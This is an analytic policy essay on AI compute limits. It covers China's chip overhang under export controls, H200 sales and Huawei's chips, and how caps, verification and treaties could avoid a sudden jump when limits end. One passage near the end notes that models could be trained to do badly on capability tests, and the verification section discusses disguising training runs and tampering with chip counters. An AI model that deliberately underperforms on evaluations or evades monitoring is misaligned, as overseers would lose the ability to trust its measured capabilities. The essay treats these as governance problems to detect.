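No country could receive and install ten times its existing chips in a day, and its rivals would keep buying chips in the meantime. Suppose a country with a tenth of the leader's chips takes two years to increase its stock tenfold. If the leader's stock grows 2.5-fold a year, it will have grown 6.25-fold by then. The restricted country would be training much better models than before, but its gap with the leader in chips would have shrunk only from tenfold to 6.25-fold.

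A laboratory would face several delays before it produced its first new model. Cottier and Bye assume that four months pass between the sale of a Huawei chip and its first use. If Nvidia's chips took as long, and a training run took another three months, the laboratory would need at least seven months to produce a model, even with a building ready. At Horinger, a building has taken about two years from the start of work on its outer shell to full operation, including about three months to install the servers. The faster construction that Tan and colleagues describe would help, but a 120-megawatt phase holds only about 60,000 B300s, so matching Colossus 2 would take about eight such phases.

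Software should cause less trouble, because most Chinese developers already know Nvidia's. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) examined 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that more than 90% were trained on Western chips. A laboratory that has since rewritten its code for Huawei's chips would have to maintain two versions.

Experience with large training runs is harder to acquire, as OpenAI's apparent two-year struggle to scale up pre-training suggests. Chinese engineers who have rented large clusters abroad already have some of this experience.

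### The H20 and H200 sales

The United States has partly reopened chip sales to China twice. A licence requirement froze orders for Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, and the company announced in July that it would get licences to resume sales. This was a poor test of how quickly Chinese laboratories can use new chips, because China already had about a million H20s, which kept working throughout, and the chip was better suited to serving users than to training.

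Few H20s reached China afterwards. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about alleged security risks in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia reported only about \$50 million of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in October 2025. The best Chinese models were still about seven months behind at the end of the year, as expected with so few new chips.

The H200 is a much better test because it matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has more memory. After President Trump allowed its sale in December 2025, the US government approved ten Chinese customers. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company may buy up to 100,000 chips but must keep most of them outside the mainland.

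| Stage | Number of H200s |
|---|---|
| US licences | Up to about 1 million, if all ten companies have the full allowance |
| Imports that Beijing might approve, as reported in July 2026 | Fewer than 200,000 |
| In storage in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 |
| Deliveries to the mainland | About 10,000 to each of several large companies |

The chips arrived slowly. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 by August. Nvidia sold \$2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. In November it said that it had stopped shipping them but did not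 explain why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). A Hong Kong news report, Now財經台's *英偉達停止向中國出貨Hopper晶片 冇交代原因* (2026), put Nvidia's data-centre revenue for that quarter at \$107.6 billion, so the sales to China were about 2% of the total.

Beijing was holding back most of the supply. It let companies import some H200s for training but wanted them to use Chinese chips for inference, so that they wouldn't become more dependent on American technology. Most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also turned to another legal chip, ordering more than 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a total list price of over \$35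 billion.

The reported size of the Hong Kong stockpile is doubtful. If Nvidia had sold all 600,000 chips in that quarter, it would have received only \$4,000 each, far less than the price of an H200. At an assumed \$30,000 each, it sold about 80,000 chips, which fits the reported deliveries much better. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the stockpile as sold, or the two people who described it to Reuters may have overstated its size.

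If the number is right, the stockpile equals more than seven Horingers. It would need roughly 0.9 gigawatts of power, which Chinese data centres could probably supply within a year or so. China already has an estimated 750,000 to a million restricted chips, as well as its H20s and Huawei chips, so the stockpile wouldn't double its compute. Even doubling it would add only about three months of frontier progress.

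No change in Chinese model releases can yet be attributed to the H200. Moonshot released K3 in July, before the first large deliveries, and a laboratory that received chips in August is unlikely to have finished a model with them by December. Ten thousand H200s could still matter to the right laboratory, because over 100 days they could perform about $3.5\times10^{25}$ FLOP, more than three times the estimated training compute of K3 or DeepSeek's V4-Pro. If ByteDance or Tencent releases a much larger model in the first half of 2027, the new chips might be part of the reason. But both companies are big enough to have other sources of compute, and the November 2026 rule will be taking away rented chips at the same time. The H200 episode is too small and too recent to show how large China's overhang is.

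### Huawei's Ascend 950

China could also regain advanced chips by making them. Huawei's main AI chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same processor but different memory. The 950PR has slower memory and is used mainly to process users' prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic. The 950DT moves data two and a half times as fast, so it is better for generating answers. The 950DT is about half as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, but it has similar memory bandwidth.

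DeepSeek already uses the 950DT to serve customers. In December 2026 it released the software it uses to run V4.1-Flash on Huawei's chips, as TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reported. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives figures from DeepSeek's live service. With prompts averaging 98,000 tokens, half of the answers began within 0.28 seconds, and the model then wrote about 138 tokens a second. Each chip could process 26,000 new prompt tokens a second. DeepSeek also gives a figure of 930,000, but it had already processed and stored 97% of those tokens.

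DeepSeek's work on shrinking the cache suits Huawei's chips so well because of those stored tokens. It also has a clear commercial reward. DeepSeek estimates that a 950DT earns about 118 yuan (\$18) an hour at off-peak prices. Epoch AI assumes the chip costs about \$20,000, so one in constant use would earn back its price in less than seven weeks, before electricity and other costs.

Training on Chinese chips is less common. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found only one notable laboratory, Zhipu (now Z.AI), whose training documents mentioned Huawei's chips, though others may train on Chinese chips without saying so. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* asks whether this is technically plausible. That many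 chips would provide enough computing power. If they were as fast as Huawei's 910C and ran at 20% of their peak speed, they could do $10^{25}$ FLOP in about two weeks. Keeping them all working together without crashes is much harder. In 2025 Blablová and Rahman described Huawei's software as unstable and poorly documented, and Huawei was sending teams of engineers to help its largest customers use it.

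The software has improved since then. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) call Huawei's system mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028. They argue that the companies need each other because Huawei has no leading laboratory to prove its chips and DeepSeek can't buy enough of Nvidia's.

Huawei's chips can also help with training indirectly, by taking over inference. Suppose a laboratory has 100 Nvidia chips and uses 60 of them to serve customers. If it moves that work to Huawei's chips, it can train with all 100 Nvidia chips instead of 40, without importing any more. This 2.5-fold increase is equivalent to about four months of frontier progress. Beijing's preference for Chinese chips in inference encourages this shift.

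### Limits in manufacturing and memory

Huawei can't yet make enough chips for this to close the gap. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei's chips for 2026 will provide about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia's. This is partly because China can't buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, fits only half as many transistors into a square millimetre as Nvidia's supplier TSMC does. SMIC's process also produces more defects. Larger pieces of silicon are more likely to contain one, which is probably why Huawei built the 950 from two pieces of about 400 square millimetres, when the 910C had two of about 665.

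High-bandwidth memory is the tighter limit for now. Manufacturers make it by stacking memory chips, and China's leading producer, CXMT, has only begun to do so in quantity. Epoch AI thinks half of Huawei's 2026 output will use slower memory instead. Another 430,000 chips will use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier, and that supply should run out this year. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

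The memory shortage should ease by then, but Nvidia's chips will be further ahead. Huawei hopes to make up for its older manufacturing process by stacking layers of circuits. It doesn't expect an AI chip of this kind until 2030, two years after Nvidia is due to ship one made with a more advanced process.

### Two earlier denials

Supercomputers offer two older examples of a country replacing technology that the United States refused to sell. In the late 1980s, the US government refused to sell India the Cray supercomputers it wanted, fearing that India would use them for nuclear weapons and missiles, and approved only a less powerful model for weather forecasting. In 1988 India set up a research centre, C-DAC, and gave it three years and roughly \$20 million to \$30 million to build an alternative.

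C-DAC finished the PARAM 8000 in 1991. It linked many small processors from the British company Inmos, whereas a Cray used a few very fast ones. This worked well for problems that programmers could split into many parts. India got around the refusal quickly and cheaply, but only by buying foreign chips, which the chip controls on China are meant to prevent.

China seems to have recovered even faster. In 2015 the US Commerce Department stopped Intel from supplying chips to upgrade Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer. In June 2016 a new Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place with 40,960 processors designed in China. It cost about \$270 million and was almost three times as fast as Tianhe-2 on the standard ranking test.

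Chinese engineers had been developing TaihuLight's family of processors for about a decade and had used an earlier version in a 2011 supercomputer, so the ban can't have produced TaihuLight in a year. Tianhe-2 is better evidence of the delay. Its upgrade used Chinese chips instead of Intel's and entered the rankings in 2018, about three years after China had planned to have the Intel version. TaihuLight also had slow memory, and it did only about two-thirds as well as the older Tianhe-2 on a test that depends more on moving data than on arithmetic.

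Both countries replaced the missing computers within a few years, and the Chinese case suggests that a country responds fastest if it was already developing its own technology. But each needed only one or a handful of machines. TaihuLight used about 41,000 processors, whereas Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026 and still provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. The computing equipment and buildings at Horinger alone have cost an estimated \$6.4 billion. A government can pay for one supercomputer even if most of the processors made for it are defective, but an AI industry needs a steady supply of chips at a price its customers will pay.

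### Whether to sell the chips

Supporters of strict controls argue that selling advanced chips would let China use the capacity it has built up. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, warns in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Chinese companies could then build some of the world's largest data centres and compete abroad.

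CFR's estimate of Huawei's output seems too low. CFR says that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 wouldn't bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's production, but by Epoch AI's figures, an increase that large would take Huawei far past what Nvidia sells now. The warning about the H200 still holds on Epoch AI's figures, since three million H200s would equal more than three years of Huawei's output at the 2026 rate.

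Critics reply that refusing to sell chips to China helps it build a supply that no foreign government can cut off. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips that already run popular models and are starting to train them, and suggests that the centre of AI development could move to China. Laboratories that can't buy from Nvidia may buy from Huawei instead, which gives their engineers a reason to fix Huawei's software. The code that DeepSeek published in December will help other companies switch. If Chinese chips become good and plentiful, the overhang will be released anyway, and the United States will have no say in the timing.

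This argument is stronger for software than for production. Huawei already has more demand than it can meet, because it lacks memory and good manufacturing equipment. More customers wouldn't fix either shortage in the next year or two, although they would help pay for factories that open later. Selling H200s would therefore take few sales from Huawei at first.

It is also unclear whether sales would keep China dependent on American chips. Beijing has been limiting imports of the H200 even though Chinese companies badly want it, so it evidently intends to build up Huawei whatever the United States decides. Its policy of allowing some H200s for training and reserving inference for Chinese chips could give its laboratories better training chips while Huawei keeps its market. Selling on those terms may be worse for the United States than either reading suggests, since it would release part of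 the overhang without preserving much influence.

If very powerful AI arrives before 2029, Huawei will probably still be making only a few per cent of Nvidia's output, and refusing to sell chips will have kept most of China's overhang in place during the most important years. If such AI arrives in the late 2030s, China will have had more than a decade to solve its memory and manufacturing problems, and export controls will have given it a strong reason to do so.

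## How limits could be designed to avoid a later jump

When a government lifts a limit, developers can use whatever built up while it was in force. The amount depends on what the limit counts, whether it changes over time, how it ends and whom it covers. Several of these choices make the later jump smaller only by making the limit delay development less.

### What to limit

A cap on the size of a training run is the least disruptive kind. Companies can keep buying chips and serving customers, and regulators need to watch only the largest runs. But it leaves the most capacity unused. In the earlier example of a three-year cap, the chip stock grew almost 16-fold while the largest run stayed the same size. Developers may also move work into whatever the cap doesn't count. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes disagreement about whether to count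 the compute that companies use after pre-training and to answer users.

A cap on total operations per year would cover experiments as well as final training runs, so laboratories could no longer shift spare compute into the search for better algorithms, as they could under a cap on single runs. But if the cap left out running models for customers, companies would keep buying chips for that purpose, and the later jump would be just as large. If the cap included it, companies would have little reason to buy more chips, but everyday use of AI could grow only as fast as models became more efficient to run.

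The AI Futures Project suggests instead limiting the share of compute a company can use to make its models more capable. The company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities work. It would also have to publish the code and results of the safety research. Regulators can't easily tell safety work from capabilities work, but a company that disguised capabilities work as safety research would have to publish it, which would help its competitors.

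If a rule limited research and training to 5% of a company's compute, a company that had previously used half could increase that work tenfold when the rule ended. The factor would be the same after ten years as after one, because the 5% grows with the company's chips. Under a fixed cap, the unused capacity compounds. The weakness of a constant share, as the AI Futures Project admits, is that most of the extra time comes while models are still fairly weak.

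None of these rules stops the stock of chips from growing. A limit on hardware can, but it has to apply to the total or to where the chips are. A limit on what each company owns is easy to get around, because ten companies can own ten times as much as one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), limits hardware by location. Outside monitored sites, nobody could combine more computing power than that of 16 H100s, which cost about \$500,000 in 2025. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s would take 18 days to reach $10^{22}$ FLOP, above which the draft requires approval, and almost five years to reach $10^{24}$, above which it bans training.

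MIRI's draft agreement lets existing chips stay in use at monitored sites so people can keep using today's models. MIRI acknowledges that this might leave other countries little time to react if a member broke the agreement. For example, Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre, has roughly the computing capacity of 1.1 million H100s. At 40% of peak speed, it could finish a $10^{27}$ FLOP training run, a thousand times the size at which the draft bans runs, in less than four weeks.

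Limiting chip production would do more to prevent a jump. MIRI thinks that if countries dismantled the existing chips and the supply chain, rebuilding them might take a decade or more. This would burden everyone who uses AI, including people who have nothing to do with frontier models. Holding production constant would still let the stock grow 3.7-fold in three years, as in the earlier example. If Nvidia had to stop expanding while Huawei didn't, the limit would mostly transfer the market to Huawei.

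Governments could also let production grow slowly. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would have them auction permits for new compute, according to *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, a summary of the plan. Suppose a government wants the largest run to grow by no more than a factor of $J$ when a cap ends after $T$ years, and training's share of the chips stays the same. The chip stock can then grow each year by a factor of at most

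$$J^{1/T}.$$

If lifting a cap on training is to cause no more than a fourfold jump, the stock can grow 59% a year under a three-year cap but only 15% a year under a ten-year cap. A long cap on training therefore needs a much tighter limit on production than a short one.

### Lowering or raising the cap

A fixed cap becomes less effective as algorithms improve. A government can lower it to stop models from becoming more capable, or raise it to keep unused capacity from building up, but these aims conflict. The table shows several paths for the cap in the three-year example, in which algorithms improve threefold a year and the chip stock grows 2.5-fold.

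| Path of the cap | Effective compute before removal | Effective compute after removal | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered threefold a year | 1 | 422 | 422-fold |
| Fixed | 27 | 422 | 16-fold |
| Raised twofold a year | 216 | 422 | 2-fold |
| Raised 2.5-fold a year | 422 | 422 | None |

Every path ends at the same level, about seven months behind the level without a cap. The paths differ in how much of the progress comes before the cap is removed and how much comes all at once when it is. With the lowered cap, developers store up better algorithms as well as chips, and the jump equals 29 months of ordinary progress. With the cap that rises 2.5-fold a year, developers use new chips as they arrive, so removing the cap changes nothing unless developers take chips away from customers.

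Lowering a cap makes sense only if the government expects to keep it until the danger has passed. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that could lower its computation limit to compensate for better algorithms. Raising the cap is better for a temporary limit, but it means accepting steadily more capable models.

A threshold for legal duties can follow the largest training run, but a cap can't do so directly, because the cap determines how large that run can be. A cap could instead limit growth, for example by forbidding anyone to use more than twice the compute of the previous year's largest run. Companies would then have a reason to train at the limit every year, even if they didn't need the model, because a smaller run would reduce next year's allowance. Raising the cap on a timetable published in advance avoids this problem.

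Governments could also require companies to wait before using new AI models for AI research. Under another AI Futures Project proposal, companies could use a model this way only if they had finished training it at least nine months earlier. Anthropic's chief executive proposes a shorter legal wait, of 60 to 90 days according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, before a new frontier model can help to improve the next one. Parekh also reports that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, it grows by a factor of about 6.4 in nine months and 1.8 in 90 days. Abolishing the rule would immediately give researchers better tools, but the jump would be no larger than the progress made during one waiting period, however long the rule had been in force. The rule is harder to enforce than a compute cap because auditors have to look at what a model is doing and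 decide whether it counts as AI research.

### Ending a limit in steps

Suppose that instead of repealing the three-year cap at once, the government raises it fourfold every six months, starting six months after the three years end. After 18 months, the third increase brings the total to 64-fold, which closes the gap that had opened between capped and uncapped runs. By then the chip stock will have grown about 62-fold since the cap began, so developers could use almost all of the last increase without turning away customers. Removing the cap afterwards would cause very little further jump in the size of training runs.

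The speed of the steps matters because chips keep accumulating in the meantime. If stored chips would allow an $R$-fold increase, the stock grows by a factor $h$ a year and the cap rises by a factor $s$ a year, developers use up the backlog after

$$t=\frac{\ln R}{\ln s-\ln h}\ \text{years}.$$

In the example, $R$ is 15.6 and $h$ is 2.5. Raising the cap fourfold every six months makes $s$ equal to 16, so the backlog would disappear in about a year and a half. If the cap rose only fourfold a year, the usual rate for uncapped runs, this would take almost six years. If it rose 2.5-fold a year or less, the backlog would never disappear.

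Steps also give people more time at the dangerous stage than a sudden repeal would, though less than they would have without a cap. If that stage lies between 100 and 1,000 units of effective compute, as in the earlier example, developers enter it with the first step and leave it with the second. They spend six months there, compared with four after a sudden repeal and 11 without a cap. They also leave it eight months later than they would after a sudden repeal. Twofold steps every three months would keep the same pace with smaller jumps.

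A timetable for lifting a limit is set before anyone knows how safe the models will be. MIRI's draft would instead tie the end of the limit to conditions, such as a record of researchers successfully solving alignment problems over several years. The AI Futures Project would move from limits on compute to limits on risk. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum, perhaps 1% a month. That is far higher than ordinary safety standards permit. American aviation rules, for example, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

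Unlike a compute cap, a limit on risk rewards a company for using safer methods even if they are less efficient. But such a limit depends on the assessors' judgment. Companies will press them for favourable estimates, and a hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it dislikes. Tests can also cause a jump if several companies pass at once after a long wait. Combining tests with a timetable of steps would reduce this danger. The timetable would set the maximum for each step, which would go ahead only if assessors had approved the models from the previous one.

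None of this helps if an agreement collapses. For that case, Plan A includes "mutually assured compute destruction". According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, another summary of the plan, each country would control switches that could disable its rival's new chips, or would build its own new data centres in third countries, where the rival could destroy them without killing anyone. If this worked, it would remove the stored hardware when it became dangerous. In the three-year example, 94% of the chips would be new by the end, so the world would also lose nearly all the computing power that serves ordinary users. An agreement might be more stable if its collapse did that much damage. But governments would have to trust switches that a rival, a hacker or an accident could trigger, and a country about to break the agreement would first try to disable them.

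### Which countries and companies to cover

If only one country adopts a cap, it probably can't keep the cap for long. MIRI's draft estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. The AI Futures Project estimates about a year, because Chinese laboratories learn a lot from American models and methods and would progress more slowly without them. A one-year cap would at least create only a small overhang. If the American chip stock grew at the rate in the example, developers could increase their largest runs 2.5-fold when the cap ended.

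Bringing in allies makes it harder for companies to move abroad and gives the group more control over chip supply. The most advanced chips depend on factories and machines in only a few countries, and *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* identifies this supply chain as a significant source of leverage. But China can still catch up if it is not part of the group. According to MIRI, even an agreement between the United States and China would probably hold for only a couple of years before another country caught up, unless the limits were also enforced elsewhere.

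*Keep the Future Human* proposes an agreement that would start with the United States, China and any other countries that make advanced chips. Members would use export controls to keep high-end hardware from countries that don't join. This would give other countries a strong reason to sign, but it could also create a regional overhang, like China's, in those that refuse.

A cap that applied both to chips inside the covered countries and to companies headquartered there would leave fewer gaps than a headquarters test alone, such as the one in the November 2026 export rule. Two governments would sometimes claim authority over the same training run, but this is manageable if they have signed the same agreement.

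### Verification in 2026

Governments can already do a good deal of monitoring without new chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 methods of monitoring, verifying or enforcing limits through hardware. Cloud companies record which chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. Software that analyses power use and network traffic has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy. Power meters and infrared images can reveal large data centres. These methods work best when nobody is trying to evade them. Researchers haven't systematically tested the software on operators who disguise their training runs, and electricity use alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation.

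A treaty between rivals needs stronger evidence, and Ansari finds that the methods it would need most are the least developed. One is a meter on the chip that counts the chip's operations. In one design, 10,000 small security circuits, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, use up an allowance that the chip's owner must renew. Together they would add about 0.5% to the H100's 80 billion transistors. Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure to inspect everything that enters or leaves the chip. Adapting counters already on the H100 would be cheapest, but engineers built those to find faults, and an owner could tamper with them.

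Metering on the chip could make it easier to enforce a plan to lift a compute limit in stages. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that could work by requiring authorisation before a large cluster runs above a set amount of compute. Regulators could then raise the limit in small steps by issuing larger allowances. However, they could also release every stored chip within hours, so the size of any jump would depend on whoever controlled the allowances.

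No working prototype of the chip meters exists. Estimates cited by Ansari put development at 18 months to four years, plus another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. If chipmakers had started in January 2026, the meters would become widespread between mid-2031 and the start of 2034. A treaty signed before then would have to rely mainly on inspectors, as MIRI's draft does at first, along with whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Ansari argues that tamper-proof chips are the wrong standard, and that it would be enough for inspectors to see when someone had interfered with a chip. This seems right for declared data centres, but it doesn't help with chips that inspectors can't find.

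Plan A is more optimistic. It estimates that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that countries could declare, and that verification equipment would add 0.1 to 1% to the cost of a new data centre. But the remaining 1% could still be a lot of compute, since 1% of Nvidia's expected output for 2026 is equivalent to about 230,000 H100s. Used together, they could reach MIRI's limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP in about three hours.

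Plan A argues that a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open projects. That is a good argument if the agreement lets open projects keep advancing. Under a complete halt, however, the secret project only has to do better than models that have stopped improving, so a halt needs much better verification than a slowdown.

### Restricting research as well

MIRI's draft would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, while allowing work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars. It argues that a limit on compute can't last without such a ban. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, MIRI's limit of 16 H100s would have to fall below one H100 within three years, and governments would eventually have to monitor home computers. Progress could also come in leaps, with little warning, or from a new kind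 of AI that needs far less compute.

In the three-year example, stopping algorithmic progress completely would extend the delay from seven months to about 23, but the jump in run size would be just as large. A research ban makes a compute cap last longer, but it doesn't replace a limit on hardware.

Enforcing such a ban would be very hard. MIRI thinks that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this research, and would verify compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. But about half of the past innovations that Barnett studied would have fitted on eight H100s, which is half the hardware that MIRI would leave unmonitored. The small number of experts is also less reassuring than it was in 2025, because AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, and someone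 without the necessary skills could ask a model to do the forbidden work. MIRI foresaw this, and says that once AI can automate much of its own development, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them.

The objection that a research ban restricts freedom may be even harder to answer. Many people outside the leading companies study machine learning, often for medicine, science or education, and a method that improves a medical model may also improve a general one. Regulators would have to decide which research within an academic field to ban, and then ask scientists what they had been working on. MIRI calls research bans controversial and normally a bad idea, but points to existing limits on publishing nuclear research. Nuclear weapons research is easier to isolate, since it mostly requires rare materials and has few everyday uses. The comparison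 is strongest if AI research could lead to human extinction, as MIRI believes, and someone who doubts that has little reason to accept the ban.

Plan A takes the opposite approach and makes AI research public, so companies gain less from racing to discover a secret method. This interferes much less with science and makes violations easier to spot. But it also creates the stock of forbidden methods that Davidson points to in criticizing Plan A.

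### Five proposals compared

Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason magazine, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. A bipartisan group of three House members is drafting the SAFE AI Act, which would create federal safety requirements for frontier AI.

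| Proposal | What it limits | Whom it covers | What could still build up |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP, unmonitored chips and some research | The US and China first, eventually all countries | Chips at monitored sites |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Computation for training and running AI | Countries that make advanced chips, and others that join | Chips, though companies would have less reason to buy them |
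| *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* | Training compute | All countries | Chips, unless another rule limits them |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, systems with precursor traits and advanced development | The US | American chips |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Growth in capabilities or in the inputs to development | Frontier developers in the US | Depends on which input the regulator limits |

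Better algorithms weaken a fixed FLOP limit but not a ban on models with certain traits, because a small model with a forbidden trait is still illegal. But a developer may discover the trait only after training the model, when someone could already copy or steal it. And if Congress repealed the ban after a few years, American companies could train the formerly banned models on chips they had bought for other work.

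The SAFE AI Act draft comes closest to addressing the pace of progress directly. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would let a Commerce Department body make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. The size of a later jump depends heavily on which of these the regulator chooses. If it limits the growth of a company's chips, little unused capacity builds up. If it limits capabilities, developers have to hold back both chips and algorithms. Suppose effective compute could grow only fourfold a year. After three years it would be 64 times its starting level, and lifting the limit would allow a 6.6-fold jump to 422 times that level.

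Regulators would also need a reliable measure of capabilities. Companies could train models to do badly on the relevant tests, but the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could detect this. They would train a model further on the tested tasks and check whether its scores rise suspiciously.

Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. At the rates in the example, the chip stock would grow fourfold in that time and the largest training runs eightfold. Companies that expected limits might buy chips and start large runs sooner. Emergency orders to stop a model would be available almost immediately. Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes these orders as targeted powers for serious and immediate dangers. A three-month halt would leave only a small backlog, since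 the chip stock would grow by about a quarter.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a rival bill, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. This might produce a different kind of jump, because a company waiting for approval could keep training stronger models in private. The public would then suddenly meet a much more capable model, even though research had never slowed down.

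### Rules on companies, or no cap

Some critics would regulate companies instead of training runs. The Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would require developers with more than \$500 million in yearly revenue to publish safety frameworks, according to a Roll Call report republished by ArcaMax. Such a rule covers everything a company does, including distillation, later training and work on small models, so it doesn't become outdated as algorithms improve. It also doesn't limit the size of training runs, so it creates no overhang.

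A revenue threshold also leaves a gap, because a start-up with rich investors can spend billions of dollars on training before it earns \$500 million a year. California's law avoids part of this problem by combining a revenue threshold with its compute threshold. The draft's most disputed feature was that it would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought its protections too weak to justify overriding state laws. Trahan's later FRONTIER Act leaves stronger state laws in place.

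Opponents of caps make a good general argument that a temporary cap on run size lets chips accumulate, that raising the cap fast enough to prevent this gives up most of the delay, and that limiting production requires cooperation from rival governments that barely trust each other. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely. He still wants to slow down, and argued in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that capabilities should advance slowly enough for work on preventing risks to keep up. His legislative proposals include risk assessments, evaluators inside the companies and a speed limit on AI that improves AI.

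Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports several of these ideas but considers Anthropic's standard for itself woefully inadequate. If companies can't yet build very powerful AI safely, evaluators will mostly watch them fail, and someone will need the authority to stop them. Supporters of a cap can accept the argument about stored chips and still want a cap, provided it is paired with limits on chip production and ends gradually. The argument is strongest against a fixed cap that one country adopts for a few years and then repeals.

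### The designs and three kinds of overhang

The last table compares the designs on regional, local and delayed overhang. Local overhang is what individual developers hold back to stay below a legal threshold. Delayed overhang is what everyone under the limit can release when it ends.

| Design | Local overhang | Delayed overhang | Regional overhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold that triggers duties | Small while the duties are light | Little | Little |
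| Fixed cap on run size | Large, since leading developers all stop at the line | Large, and grows every year | Large if only one country adopts it |
| Cap lowered as algorithms improve | Large, and reaches smaller developers over time | Largest, because algorithms accumulate too | Large if only one country adopts it |
| Cap raised as fast as the chip stock grows | Small | Little, unless developers take chips from customers | Small |
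| Minimum shares for customers and safety | None at any particular run size | Large, but doesn't grow with time | Moderate if only one country adopts them |
| Limit on chip production | None | Small if production nearly stops | Small if all major producers take part |
| Waiting period before AI can improve AI | None | No more than the waiting period | Small |
| Chip export control | Some, in chips that designers keep just below the line | Skills and methods that more chips would make more useful | Large |
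| Rules on companies | Small, near the revenue line | None | None |
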